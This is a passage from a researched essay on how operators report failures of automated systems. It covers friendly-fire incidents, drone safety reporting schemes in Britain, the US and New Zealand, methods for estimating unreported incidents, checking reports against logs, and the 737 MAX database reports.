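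More recently, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the mistake. So the Navy's approach has not prevented friendly fire either. It is hard to judge which service's approach works better from a handful of shootings, especially because ships and land batteries face different threats and have different amounts of time to respond.

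### When the nearest person takes the blame

After the second Patriot shooting, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because the director did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Elish (2019) calls this kind of outcome a *moral crumple zone*. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

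One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber's system disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking while it was driving the car. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts.

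At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and that the operators based their decision on a misleading gauge.

An operator who expects this kind of blame might say nothing, or describe every fault in the equipment and leave out their own part. Or they might accept the blame in advance. A safety driver who writes "I should have been paying more attention" may sincerely believe that this explains the event, and so never mention that the car gave no warning. This response is the closest to deference, because the driver treats the machine's behaviour as normal and their own as the fault. Elish doesn't study reporting, but suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.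 For the same reason, they might not report a design problem.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after highly publicised accidents. Most near misses never make the news, so an operator who reports one has more to fear from a manager than from the press.

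Experiments on blame have also produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one in which people blamed an automated driver less than the human sharing control with it when both made mistakes. In another experiment it describes, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

### What drone pilots say went wrong

The drone reports that ASRS received between April 2021 and June 2024 suggest that operators do not usually shield the machine from blame. *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems* (Hooey) reports that 275 of the 321 people who used the drone form ticked at least one contributing factor, and they could tick several.

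| Contributing factor | Reporters | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, ground station, control link or software | 161 | 59% |
| Airspace permission or FAA rules | 154 | 56% |
| Human factors | 125 | 45% |
| Environment | 42 | 15% |
| Weather | 23 | 8% |

The equipment and human-factors totals add up to 286, so at least 11 people must have ticked both. Many more may have done so.

People also blamed equipment for events that were not obviously equipment failures. On a separate question about the type of event, reporters ticked "equipment issue", "fly away", "lost link" or "un/controlled descent" 80 times, and 62 people gave no type. Even if these were 142 different people who all ticked the equipment factor, at least 19 others must have ticked it for something else, such as a collision or entering airspace without permission. One commercial pilot flew after an app showed no flight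 restrictions, then learned that a restriction shown on a second app had been in force.

These counts are good evidence that drone operators will name equipment when they report. They can't show how many operators defer to the drone, because anyone who decided that it must have been right probably didn't write in. The equipment category is also broad, since it would cover a dead battery as well as software that made a strange decision. Of the reports that NASA had fully processed, 71 percent involved drones under manual control.

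Reporters also have an incentive to blame equipment. To have a penalty waived, a pilot must show that a violation was inadvertent, and a faulty app is evidence of that. A fair test of whether reporters overstate equipment faults would compare the causes they ticked with the causes investigators found for the same events.

Some reporters describe only their own mistake when the event might also point to a design problem. One pilot flew above the 400-foot limit because the drone's display was in metres, and afterwards wrote down the conversion and memorised it. The pilot described this only as a personal lapse, but a designer could have seen a reason to display the limit in the pilot's chosen units.

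Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues found a similar tendency in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026). They ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total, using stories about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake. It was unclear whether the human employee or their teammate had caused it. In the first study, people imagined being the employee and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They averaged 47.81 when the teammate was an AI system and 40.81 when it was a person. The gap was about ten points in two later studies that also asked people to judge themselves. In the second study, people saw the AI as less autonomous, which may explain why they assigned more of the responsibility to the human.

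This result counts against the idea that people automatically blame the machine to protect themselves. But participants were imagining a loan decision and had no job or licence to lose, so the result may not apply to a pilot who has just crashed a drone.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. A decision aid left each person with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. Operators might therefore fail to mention that the system had left them only one choice, so an analyst should ask what other actions the system allowed.

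### Making it easier to disagree with a machine

Operators can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. At the robotaxi company, the console could hide the car's suggestion in two requests per shift until the assistant had recorded a judgement, such as whether a van was parked or waiting to pull out. With 90 shifts a month, that would produce 180 independent judgements. If 5 percent of them differed from the car's suggestions, engineers would have nine cases a month to examine without anyone having to decide that a disagreement was worth reporting.

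This takes extra time, so it would be more practical in a stationary car than in moving traffic, and a Patriot crew with ten seconds could not do it at all. People who delegate work to AI agents could easily do it by noting what result they expect before they read the agent's summary.

Operators should fill in the report form from memory, then add what the log shows in a separate box without editing their first version. An analyst can then investigate any differences between the two. Either may be wrong. The Vincennes crew's recollections were wrong and the system's data were right, but in the Post Office case the records were wrong.

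Colleagues could collect reports too. A supervisor who says "it was probably me" to an engineer might hear "mine does that as well" from another supervisor. The colleague would need training in confidentiality and should preferably work in another city, so that they don't know the rota. But colleagues can all hold the same mistaken belief. In a Patriot unit in 2002, a crew member who doubted the software might well have found only colleagues who trusted it.

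Publishing a list of known faults would show operators, as the Navy's manual did, that the machine can be wrong. Some operators would not bother to report a fault that was already on the list, so the list should include a request to report repeat sightings.

The Army now teaches Patriot trainees to question and check the system's classifications. Hawley thought perhaps the most important change after 2003 was accepting that the system can be wrong. But similar incidents occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training also can't help if managers overrule operators' concerns, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that some of its testers had said felt slightly off.

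Little direct evidence shows that deference lowers the number of reports, or that any of these remedies would raise it. Elish examined accidents and press coverage, Nyilasy and colleagues used imagined mistakes, and Hawley studied training and weapons tests, but none of them measured reporting rates. ASRS counts only the reports that people chose to send.

A company could test part of the idea cheaply by varying the prompts described earlier, which are sent after a log shows an anomaly. At two per shift, there would be about 180 prompts a month. Half, chosen at random, could show the supervisor the log entry first, while the rest would ask only what the supervisor remembers. If 45 percent of the answers given without seeing the entry mentioned something missing from the log, compared with 30 percent of those given after seeing it, one month of answers would be barely enough to distinguish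 the difference from chance. Two or three months would be safer, since the same 24 people would be answering repeatedly. The experiment would show whether seeing the log changes what people write when asked, but not whether they would have reported anything unprompted.

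## Estimating how much goes unreported

Suppose a robotaxi company receives 40 failure reports from its supervisors in October and 20 in November. The cars may have improved, fewer of them may have been on the road, or the supervisors may have noticed fewer failures or grown tired of writing reports. To calculate a failure rate, the company needs the number of failures and the hours driven. The cars record their hours, but the company knows only about the failures that somebody reported.

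Many schemes have neither number. *Detection and Notification*, a handbook chapter on incident reporting, quotes a review of the Royal College of Anaesthetists' incident scheme in Britain. The reviewers ruled out using the scheme to calculate "absolute incident rates" because they did not know how many incidents had gone unreported, and even the Department of Health did not know how many anaesthetics patients received each year.

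Counts can also change when reporting rules change. In July 2026 the European Union added drone events, including some flights planned beyond their permitted limits, to the list of events that people must report, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage*. European totals could therefore rise even if drones fly as they did before.

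### The British drone survey

In 2022 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) tried to find out how many drone incidents it was missing. It had been receiving an average of 44 mandatory reports a month about drones and model aircraft. There were about 270,000 registered flyers, but drone users sent only a quarter of the reports, or about 11 a month. Airports, air traffic controllers and pilots of crewed aircraft sent most of the rest. These figures come from the *CAA RPAS Safety Reporting Project Discovery Summary Report* (2022), where RPAS stands for remotely piloted aircraft systems.

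The CAA hired three consultancies for a six-week study. They interviewed 31 people and organisations and emailed a survey to 277,245 drone users, of whom 32,933 (12 percent) replied. Nearly all the replies came from people flying in the "Open" category, which covers low-risk flights. Another 935 came from the "Specific" category, which covers riskier flights that need the CAA's authorisation.

The UK CAA's *CAA RPAS Safety Reporting Project Survey Summary and Results* (2022) found that 1.35 percent of Open category respondents and 8.39 percent of Specific category respondents had ever reported a safety event. In the Open category, 634 people had given up on a report because the process was too difficult, more than the 359 who had ever sent one. Another question found that 591 thought they might have seen or been involved in an event they should have reported but didn't.

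The CAA estimated from answers like these that about 58 reports a month were missing. It seems to have spread 600 to 700 missing reports over one year, although the survey asked whether people had *ever* failed to report something. That would make the estimate too high. But the estimate also covers only the people who replied, about one in eight of those who received the survey, which would make it too low.

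### Four benchmarks

The CAA also estimated how many reports a month it ought to be receiving, using four methods that gave very different answers.

- *67 a month*: The CAA added up the 810 reports that various British organisations received in 2021 and divided by 12. It assumed that each report described a different event, although its own guidance tells users to report some events to several organisations. It also left out about 12,000 police records, which included automatic detections of drones. Adding them would have pushed the benchmark above 1,000. In any case, adding up reports cannot reveal events that nobody reported.
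- *130 a month*: The CAA scaled up Australia's reports from 2019 to match Britain's larger number of registered flyers. It assumed that Australia had 50,000 drone flyers. If Australia really had 100,000, the benchmark would fall to 65. Australian pilots presumably leave some events unreported too.
- *186 a month*: The CAA assumed that Open flyers would report as often as Specific ones, and so multiplied 30 reports a month by 8.39 ÷ 1.35. But most Specific pilots fly several times a month, while most Open flyers go out a few times a year, so Specific pilots have more events to report. The starting figure of 30 is also well above the 11 a month that came from drone users. It presumably includes reports from controllers and others, which would not increase if hobbyists became more diligent.
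- *468 a month*: The CAA estimated how many hours drones fly and applied a rate of 140 reports per 100,000 hours, which it took from general aviation (mostly private and training flights in crewed aircraft). This implies about 334,000 hours of drone flying a month.

The rate behind the highest benchmark looks wrong. The UK CAA gives 140 as a rate per 100,000 hours in one place and as the number of general aviation reports per month in another. Its later figures fit the monthly number better. The CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026) lists more than 2,300 general aviation reports in 2025 and about 636,000 flying hours, or roughly 360 reports per 100,000 hours. At that rate the benchmark would be about 1,200 a month. Even a correct rate would apply poorly to drones, because many general aviation reports come from air traffic controllers, mostly about aircraft coming too close together, and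 controllers don't watch hobbyists' drones over fields.

Each of the four methods estimates how many reports Britain would receive under an assumption about who reports and how often, not how many events happened. The UK CAA acknowledged that it could not compare drones with other kinds of aviation "with any confidence", but it averaged the four benchmarks to get 213 reports a month and concluded that reporting was too low by up to a factor of ten. The survey is good evidence that drone users leave events unreported, since hundreds of them said so. The factor of ten deserves little weight because it depends entirely on the 468 benchmark.

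### Why drone users did not report

Asked what would stop people reporting, 45 percent of survey respondents chose having to report the same event to more than one organisation. The CAA counted 14 possible places to send a report. Respondents also chose not realising that an event needed reporting (38 percent) and not knowing whom to tell (36 percent). Yet 81 percent of Open respondents had described themselves as very or fairly familiar with the reporting requirements, so many people probably know the rules less well than they think.

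Fear of punishment was almost as common an answer, chosen by 43 percent of Specific respondents. The interviews suggest some reasons. Some pilots had departed from their own operations manual and worried that a report would reveal it. Commercial operators worried that rivals would use their reports against them. Others complained that the official form asked about runways and flight commanders, or that reports vanished into "a black hole".

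The CAA was most struck by how many drone users did not think of themselves as part of aviation. They saw a drone as a tool for a job, and one of the organisations that train and assess drone pilots compared a minor crash to a builder dropping a hammer on site. A remote supervisor of robotaxis, or an accountant using an AI agent, may see their system the same way, and a form written for airline pilots would suit them poorly.

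### What the CAA did next

The CAA had planned to test improvements and introduce the ones that worked. It dropped the trials, partly because it doubted that drone users would respond. It also worried that its old technology and slow internal procedures could not handle more reports, and that reporters would wait even longer for a reply. Instead it began more planning, which it called "Discovery Plus". In July 2026 the CAA was still promising on the programme's web page, the UK CAA's *Gathering and sharing information on safety related occurrences*, to share a plan for the next phase "when we have it".

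Drone users now submit reports through a newer online portal, ECCAIRS 2. They can do so anonymously, according to the UK CAA's *Reporting serious incidents and near misses*. The UK CAA's *AMC1 Article 19(2) Safety Information* gives separate flowcharts for the two categories of flying and recommends CHIRP as an additional channel. It is hard to credit the study with all of these changes, because the CAA was already working on the new portal in 2022.

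Drone operators sent the CAA 226 reports in 2024 and 206 in 2025. The 2025 total is about 17 a month, compared with 11 before the study. But flyer registrations rose from about 450,000 in February 2025 to 621,000 in May 2026. On those figures, the CAA received about 50 reports per 100,000 registered flyers in 2024 and 33 in 2025. The drop doesn't prove that people became less willing to report, since registrations don't measure how much people fly.

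Accidents and serious incidents involving drones also fell, from 60 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. That could mean safer flying or fewer reports. The 2024 figure rose after the UK CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025) put it at 55. Late additions may raise the 2025 figure too, so the fall may turn out smaller.

The consultants had suggested collecting flying hours, and the CAA now does so for a small part of the industry. DroneXL (2026) reports that the CAA gathered data on 1,672 flights beyond the pilot's sight between October 2024 and March 2026. The flights totalled a little over 350 hours, about a thousandth of the flying that the 468 benchmark implied for a single month.

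### NASA's drone reports

The American scheme has the same difficulty. ASRS received 692 reports about drones between April 2021 and June 2024. Drone operators submitted 340 of these, or about nine a month. By the end of that period, Americans had registered nearly 800,000 drones. Hooey shows that total drone reports rose from 180 in 2022 to 208 in 2023, with 137 in the first half of 2024. Drone flying may have become more hazardous or more common. Publicity could also explain the increase, since visits to NASA's page for drone operators rose by about 45 percent in 2023.

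Manual flights account for 71 percent of the 265 reports that NASA had fully processed. That share alone doesn't show that automatic flight is safer, because it also depends on how much flying pilots do in each mode. If pilots spend half their flying time in manual control, manual flight produces about two and a half times as many reports per hour as other flight. If they spend 90 percent of their time in manual control, other flight produces nearly four times as many reports per hour as manual flight.

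Even with the right hours, the comparison would be between numbers of reports rather than numbers of failures, and pilots may miss failures more often during automatic flight.

### Comparing reports with other evidence

A more direct approach is to ask people about all their incidents, including those they did not report. Walton and Henderson (2023), in *Safety Occurrence Reporting amongst New Zealand Uncrewed Aircraft Users*, surveyed 92 drone users about seven kinds of event that the country's regulator wants reported, such as loss of control and damage to other people's property. Forty-five of them gave details of 427 such events since 2015. They had reported 2.74 percent of the events, or about 12, to the regulator, and had not reported 86 percent to anyone, including their own organisation.

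The average pilot in the survey had reported 29 percent of their events, but only 14 percent of all events had been reported, because some of the pilots with the most events had reported none. Pilots most often said they had not reported an event because it had not seemed serious enough. Those who had taken a course in drone operations were more likely to report.

These percentages should not be applied to other countries. Walton and Henderson recruited most of their participants through social media and relied on memories up to seven years old. New Zealand recommends these reports rather than requiring them, and had no confidential scheme. As in the British survey, participants could count only the events they had noticed.

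Independent observers can catch some events that the people doing the work miss. According to a review of the anaesthetists' scheme, self-reports in earlier studies captured only about 30 percent of the incidents that an observer recorded. This comparison is more convincing than the CAA's benchmarks because both figures describe the same work. But an observer is expensive, may change how people behave, and might have to wait months to see a rare failure. Observers can also miss incidents, so the true share may be below 30 percent.

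Hospitals have also compared reports with records. *Detection and Notification* describes a study by Jha and colleagues, who looked for patients harmed by drugs in nine hospital units over eight months. Reviewers who read the patients' charts found 398 cases. A computer program that searched for warning signs, such as a request for an antidote, produced 2,620 alerts, and a reviewer confirmed 275 of them. Nurses and pharmacists voluntarily reported 23 cases. Together the three methods found 617 different cases, only 4 percent of which were voluntarily reported.

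In a 2013 study of robotic surgery, Cooper and colleagues looked for complications in news stories and court records, then checked whether the American medical regulator had received a report of each one. Some reports were late or missing. This method can establish that a database is incomplete, but not how many reports are missing, because most complications never reach a newspaper or a court. A robotaxi scheme could use it as a simple first test by searching for videos of stuck cars and checking how many of those events its supervisors had reported.

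### From 1,000 malfunctions to 40 reports

A malfunction reaches a reporting scheme only if an operator notices it, recognises it as the system's fault and decides to report it. The figures below are invented to show how quickly losses at each of these steps accumulate.

| Step | Share that passes | Events left | Events left if operators notice half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system malfunctions | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
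| The operator notices | 40%, falling to 20% | 400 | 200 |
| The operator attributes it to the system | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| The operator reports it | 20% | 40 | 20 |

At first, the scheme receives 40 reports, which cover 4 percent of the malfunctions. When operators notice half as many malfunctions, reports fall to 20, although the system's safety hasn't changed. A manager who saw only the reports might conclude that the system had become safer.

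Dividing 40 reports by 4 percent gives an estimate of 1,000 malfunctions, but this estimate is unreliable because small errors in the three shares multiply. Suppose the only available estimates are that operators notice between 30 and 50 percent of malfunctions, attribute between 40 and 60 percent of those to the system, and report between 10 and 30 percent of those they attribute to it. The 40 reports could then represent between about 440 and 3,300 malfunctions.

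The calculation is more useful for deciding what to fix. The simulator sessions described earlier measure how many faults operators notice, and trainers can ask afterwards what the operators thought had caused them. A confidential survey like the New Zealand one gives a rough idea of how many faults operators report. If they notice most faults but report few of them, a shorter form or better protection for those who report might help. If they notice few, the company should change the display, because a better form would make little difference.

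### Estimating the total from two sources

A scheme can also estimate what it is missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose that over a year the robotaxi company's logs flag 200 faults and its supervisors report 60, and that 30 faults appear on both lists. The logs therefore caught 30 of the 60 faults that supervisors reported, or half. If the logs also caught half of all the faults, there must have been 400:

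200 × 60 ÷ 30 = 400

The two lists contain 230 different faults (200 + 60 − 30), so about 170 of the estimated 400 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Because the two lists have only 30 faults in common, chance alone could easily move the estimated total to 300 or 500.

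The method assumes the two sources are independent, meaning supervisors are equally likely to report a fault whether or not the logs flagged it. In practice, faults that are easy to detect in the logs are often easy for supervisors to notice too. For example, a car that brakes violently will trigger the log and startle the supervisor, while one that passes a little too close to a cyclist may do neither.

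Suppose there were 1,000 faults, of which 400 were obvious and 600 were too subtle for either the logs or the supervisors to detect. The logs flag half of the obvious faults, which is 200. Supervisors report 15 percent of the 400 obvious faults, which is 60, and 30 of those are also in the logs. The company would have the same figures as before and would again estimate 400 faults, missing all 600 subtle ones. Shared blind spots always lower the estimate in this way.

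Prompting operators about anomalies in the log, as described earlier, causes a similar error. If it produced 30 extra reports of faults that the logs had already flagged, supervisors would have reported 90 faults, 60 of them also in the logs. The estimate would fall to 200 × 90 ÷ 60 = 300, even though the same faults had occurred. Analysts should therefore leave prompted reports out of this calculation.

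Other mistakes push the estimate up. If supervisors don't report faults because they know the log has recorded them, fewer faults will appear on both lists. The same happens if analysts fail to match a report to its log entry. Ten missed matches would raise the estimate from 400 to 600, so analysts should match reports to log entries while they still have exact times and places. They should discard false alarms before matching, since nearly nine in ten alerts in the hospital study turned out not to be cases of harm.

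It can be hard to tell whether an estimate is too high or too low, as the hospital figures show. The three methods' totals add up to 696, but they found only 617 different cases, so the chart reviewers and the computer had at most 79 cases in common. The formula then gives a total of at least 398 × 275 ÷ 79, or about 1,385, more than twice the 617 cases found. But Jha and colleagues concluded that different methods capture different kinds of event. If so, the overlap may be small partly for that reason, and 1,385 could be too high.

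An underestimate is more likely for a remotely supervised car because the supervisor sees the road through the same cameras that feed the car's software. A dirty lens could hide a cyclist from both. To find such faults, the company could check a third source that doesn't depend on the car's sensors, such as complaints from cyclists or the notices that Californian police officers can now write.

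## Checking whether a report is true

The estimates above count every report as a real fault. But operators can misjudge a distance, remember events in the wrong order or blame the wrong part of the machine. An engineer who acts on a mistaken report may make the design worse. A scheme needs a way to decide how far to trust each account.

### How ASRS processes a report

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the scheme's staff handle reports in this order:

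1. They stamp each report with the date and time it arrived.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They put it in a broad category and decide how much more work it deserves. If it describes a hazard, they can already send out an alert message.
3. Analysts bring together reports of the same event, so a captain and a first officer who both write in produce one record.
4. They choose which reports to analyse fully. For the others, the scheme keeps only the broad category.
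5. An analyst codes each chosen report in standard terms and may telephone the reporter to clarify it. The answers go into the record.
6. Staff remove the identifying details and return the identity strip.
7. Someone checks the coding, and the record enters the public database.
8. Staff destroy the original report, both on paper and in electronic form.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day. If the two analysts who read each report spent five minutes each on it, screening alone would take 68 hours a day, or full-time work for eight or nine people.

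None of these steps establishes whether the event happened. An analyst may notice that an account makes no technical sense, but the final review checks how the report was coded, not whether it is accurate. NASA warns users of its data that after de-identification "any verification of information submitted to ASRS would be limited".

Deleting names protects reporters but also prevents follow-up questions. Suppose a drone pilot reports a sudden climb in March, and a second report in May suggests that a particular setting caused it. If the first pilot's name has been deleted by then, nobody can ask how they had set it.

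A scheme can hold names for longer, as CHIRP does, and accept a longer period of risk. It could also give each reporter a random code and post its questions on a page that only someone with the code can open. The scheme could then delete the name and still ask questions, although many reporters would never look at the page. With either method, the analyst should first ask what only the reporter can answer, such as who else saw the event and which clock they read the time from. Some calls produce no new information, as when an analyst called a search-and-rescue pilot who had flown a demonstration outside the permitted county.

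### Five levels of support

A scheme can record how well supported each report is, so that readers don't mistake a single account for an established fault.

| Level | What the scheme has | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An account of something the system could have done | Saving the logs and calling the reporter |
| Clarified | The reporter's answers to an analyst's questions, which fit the account | Publishing it as one operator's experience and searching for similar reports |
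| Corroborated by another person | A matching account from someone who had not heard the first one | Telling other operators and asking the company for an explanation |
| Matched to a log | A recording that shows the behaviour | Asking the company to find the cause, and to restrict the feature if it is dangerous |
| Reproduced | A test in which engineers make the fault happen again | Changing the design, then repeating the test |

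Reports don't have to pass through the levels in order. For example, a drone pilot may attach a log on the first day. Even a true report may never get past "clarified" if nobody else was there and the company has deleted the recording.

An event can be plausible even if it is unlikely. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It describes software that invents accident scenarios and scores a combination of causes as more plausible if parts of it have led to the same outcome at least once in past ASRS reports. That test suits aviation, which has decades of reports. A scheme for a new kind of machine should check whether the design allows the reported behaviour, because a new fault may have no precedent.

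A severe hazard may justify a warning even at this first level. For example, an analyst who has read the report of the robotaxi stopping on the tram tracks, but has not yet called the assistant, might think there is a 10 percent chance that the new software often does this. If it does, there might be a 2 percent chance of a collision with a tram in the two weeks needed to check. The overall chance of a collision is then 1 in 500. Telling 24 supervisors to watch for tracks would take five minutes each, or two hours in total, which is worth spending to reduce that risk. Grounding the whole fleet would be far more disruptive and should need better evidence. The warning should describe the report as unconfirmed, and the scheme should send few such warnings, since supervisors will stop reading them if most turn out to be wrong.

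The organisation that receives a warning can often check it more easily than the scheme can. After ASRS passed on a report about a holding pattern near the Gipper navigation beacon, the FAA compared its charts and found that two of them gave different directions for the turn.

Reproducing a fault is the strongest support for a report, but failing to reproduce it proves little if the fault is rare. If a car stops on the tracks in an average of one in 200 crossings, engineers who try 100 crossings have a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.995¹⁰⁰). They would need about 600 crossings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

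### What a log can settle

A log can usually show where a machine went. In one report in NASA's collection, a hobbyist flew a DJI Mavic 3 from a roof balcony, intending to keep clear of a secure site across the water. Police arrived that evening with a screenshot of the flight track. The hobbyist compared it with their own copy of the track and accepted that the drone had crossed the restricted area and a neighbouring prison.

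The track could not show why, but the hobbyist explained in the report that the app they normally used to check airspace had shut down, and that the chart they used instead did not mark the restriction. They also reported that the drone was flying backwards, with its main camera facing away from the direction of travel. A designer could act on each of these facts.

A log can also support an operator's account without revealing the cause. In ASRS record 1860770, which Hooey summarises, an Autel EVO II drone did not respond to its pilot and crashed into a wall. The flight log showed almost continuous downward input while the drone failed to descend, which suggests that the pilot had not pushed the wrong stick. The cause remained unknown. Signals from a disguised phone mast less than 50 feet away might have interfered with the drone, or the drone's equipment might have failed, perhaps in the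 unit that senses its movement.

In a case like this, it matters which device made the log. If the drone recorded the downward command, the radio link was working and the fault was probably on board. If only the controller recorded it, the command may never have reached the drone.

### When the log and the operator disagree

In the earlier example, a remote assistant saw a robotaxi pull out in front of a cyclist who did not appear on the car's map. The car's log lists no cyclist, but this is no evidence either way, because the log lists only the objects that the car's software detected. The assistant reported that the software failed to detect the cyclist, and the log would be the same whether that was true or the assistant had imagined the cyclist.

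An analyst should therefore ask what the log would contain if the operator were right. For the cyclist, the useful recording is the raw video, before the software interpreted it. If the cyclist is in the video but missing from the list, the company has found a fault in its detection software. If the video clearly shows an empty road, the assistant was probably mistaken. If the camera was dirty or pointing elsewhere, only someone who was at the junction could settle the question.

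The same test can count against an operator. If a supervisor says they pressed the stop button but the car kept going, the console should have recorded the press. If the console reliably records other presses, a missing entry is good evidence that they didn't press it.

Whatever the analyst concludes, the record should keep both versions.

### Clocks that disagree

Some conflicts between a log and an operator's account come from mismatched clocks. In the tram example, suppose the console recorded the assistant approving the path around the van at 7:18:42 pm, but the car recorded receiving that approval at 7:18:05. If the radio delay was well under a second, the console's clock was about 37 seconds ahead of the car's.

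An analyst who overlooked the 37-second difference between the clocks might conclude that the car had driven around the van before anyone approved it. To correct the error, the analyst should subtract 37 seconds from every console time, then check the result against a second message. If the console recorded the instruction to pull forward at 7:21:10 and the car received it at 7:20:33, the difference is still 37 seconds and the correction holds. If the difference has changed, one of the clocks is running fast or slow.

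A gap of a whole number of hours usually means that one device uses universal time or missed the change to winter time. Times that people remember are even less precise, so an analyst should match a report to a log by the order of events and use the stated time only to narrow the search.

### Who controls the log

The company that builds a machine usually decides what the machine logs, how long the log is kept and who can decode it. That company may also have the most to lose from what is in the log. The maker of the drone lost near the Angel of the North said it could not tell whether the pilot or the aircraft was at fault. A pilot who could not read the log would have had to accept that statement without checking it.

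A scheme can reduce this dependence by agreeing on terms before the first report arrives. It should receive the raw file as well as the company's summary, with a description of each field and a list of what the machine does not record. Somebody outside the company should be able to read the file. On the day of the event, the company could also send a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code will no longer match if anyone alters the file later, but it can't show that the original recording was complete.

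### Requesting data without exposing the reporter

If the company refuses to hand over a whole month of logs to hide which one matters, the scheme can use several narrower methods.

- *A regular sample*: the scheme asks for the logs of ten shifts every week, including weeks with no reports. It normally picks all ten at random, and when it needs a particular shift it replaces one of them. The company can't tell which request matters, or whether any does.
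- *A standing copy*: the company sends every takeover log to a separate store as a matter of routine. The scheme searches the store itself, and the company can't see the searches.
- *The operator's own copy*: many drone pilots can export their logs and attach them. An employee should not do this without permission, because downloading company data could expose them or give the company grounds for dismissal.
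- *Another organisation's records*: a tram company might have video of its crossing. The scheme should ask for several hours of it, and should not mention that an employee of the robotaxi company had written in.

The regular sample is probably best for a small fleet, because it needs little data and works the same way every week. But the company must keep its recordings until the request arrives. If it keeps video for 30 days and a report arrives on day 29, the video will be gone before next week's sample.

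### The 737 MAX reports

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. Within days, journalists searching the ASRS database found that American pilots had reported the same model pitching its nose down.

In the first report, the captain had just engaged the autopilot after take-off when the first officer called out "Descending!" The captain disconnected the autopilot and climbed. SABC News quotes the captain as saying that "neither of us could find an inappropriate setup error". In the second report, from November 2018, the nose dropped two or three seconds after the captain engaged the autopilot. The pilot put the descent rate at 1,200 to 1,500 feet per minute, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. That aircraft also recovered once the crew turned off the autopilot.

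Investigators suspected that the Lion Air crash involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down, so reports of a nose dropping without a command were easy to connect with it. CNN's *Pilots complained about the 737 Max in a federal database* (2019) described the two reported events accurately, but Fortune (2019) gave the second descent as 1,200 to 1,500 feet per second instead of per minute, which is faster than sound. The newspapers also disagreed about the number of complaints. The Star-Telegram found three, and the Dallas Morning News, which broke the story, found five.

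The reports did not match MCAS. According to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, MCAS as Boeing first delivered it activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the nose was apparently too high relative to the airflow. In both reports, the descent began with the autopilot on and stopped when the pilots disconnected it. In the Ethiopian crash, by contrast, MCAS took control five seconds after the pilots disengaged the autopilot, according to The Seattle Times. Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines pilot, pointed out the difference at the time, saying of the reported events, "That's not to say it's not a problem, but it is not the MCAS," The Spokesman-Review reported.

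The accounts were plausible and detailed, and may well have been true, but they were poor evidence about the crashes. They could still have revealed a separate fault in the autopilot or a mistake in setting it up. The airlines' flight data might have shown which it was, but the public records didn't name the pilots or their airlines, so outsiders couldn't match an account to a flight.

Two other accounts came closer to the real problem. HeraldNet mentions a third pilot, who complained that Boeing had not explained changes to the aircraft's automation. Quartz's *The FAA sees no problems in how it okayed Boeing's 737 Max* reports that Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told lawmakers that none of the 24 ASRS reports about the MAX related to MCAS. But he said that, as far as he knew, the pilots' manuals had no specific instruction on MCAS. An analyst searching only for uncommanded dives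 would have set aside the third pilot's complaint.

The other account came from a crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. According to the NTSB, they worked through three checklists, including the one for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the tail surface that holds the nose up or down moves by itself. They adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and about a light for a pressure difference. The NTSB's account does not list the moving stabiliser among the problems he reported. If asked what the crew did, as in question 8 on the model form, he would probably have mentioned the stabiliser checklist.

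### Three reports or one report three times

Quartz notes that ASRS reports about the MAX increased after the Lion Air crash. The captain in the first autopilot report said the crew had filed it partly because of "the concerns with the MAX 8 nose down stuff". Publicity had affected which events pilots reported, though it didn't change what this crew saw. Several reports prompted by the same news are weaker evidence than the same number from people who hadn't heard it.

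The difference can be large. Suppose three robotaxi supervisors report that the cars ignore road workers' hand-held stop signs. Before the reports, engineers thought there was a 10 percent chance of such a fault, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to arrive if the fault is real as if it is not. Statisticians call that number the *likelihood ratio*, and each independent report multiplies the odds by it:

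- After one report, the odds are 3 to 9, or 25 percent.
- After two, they are 9 to 9, or 50 percent.
- After three, they are 27 to 9, or 75 percent.

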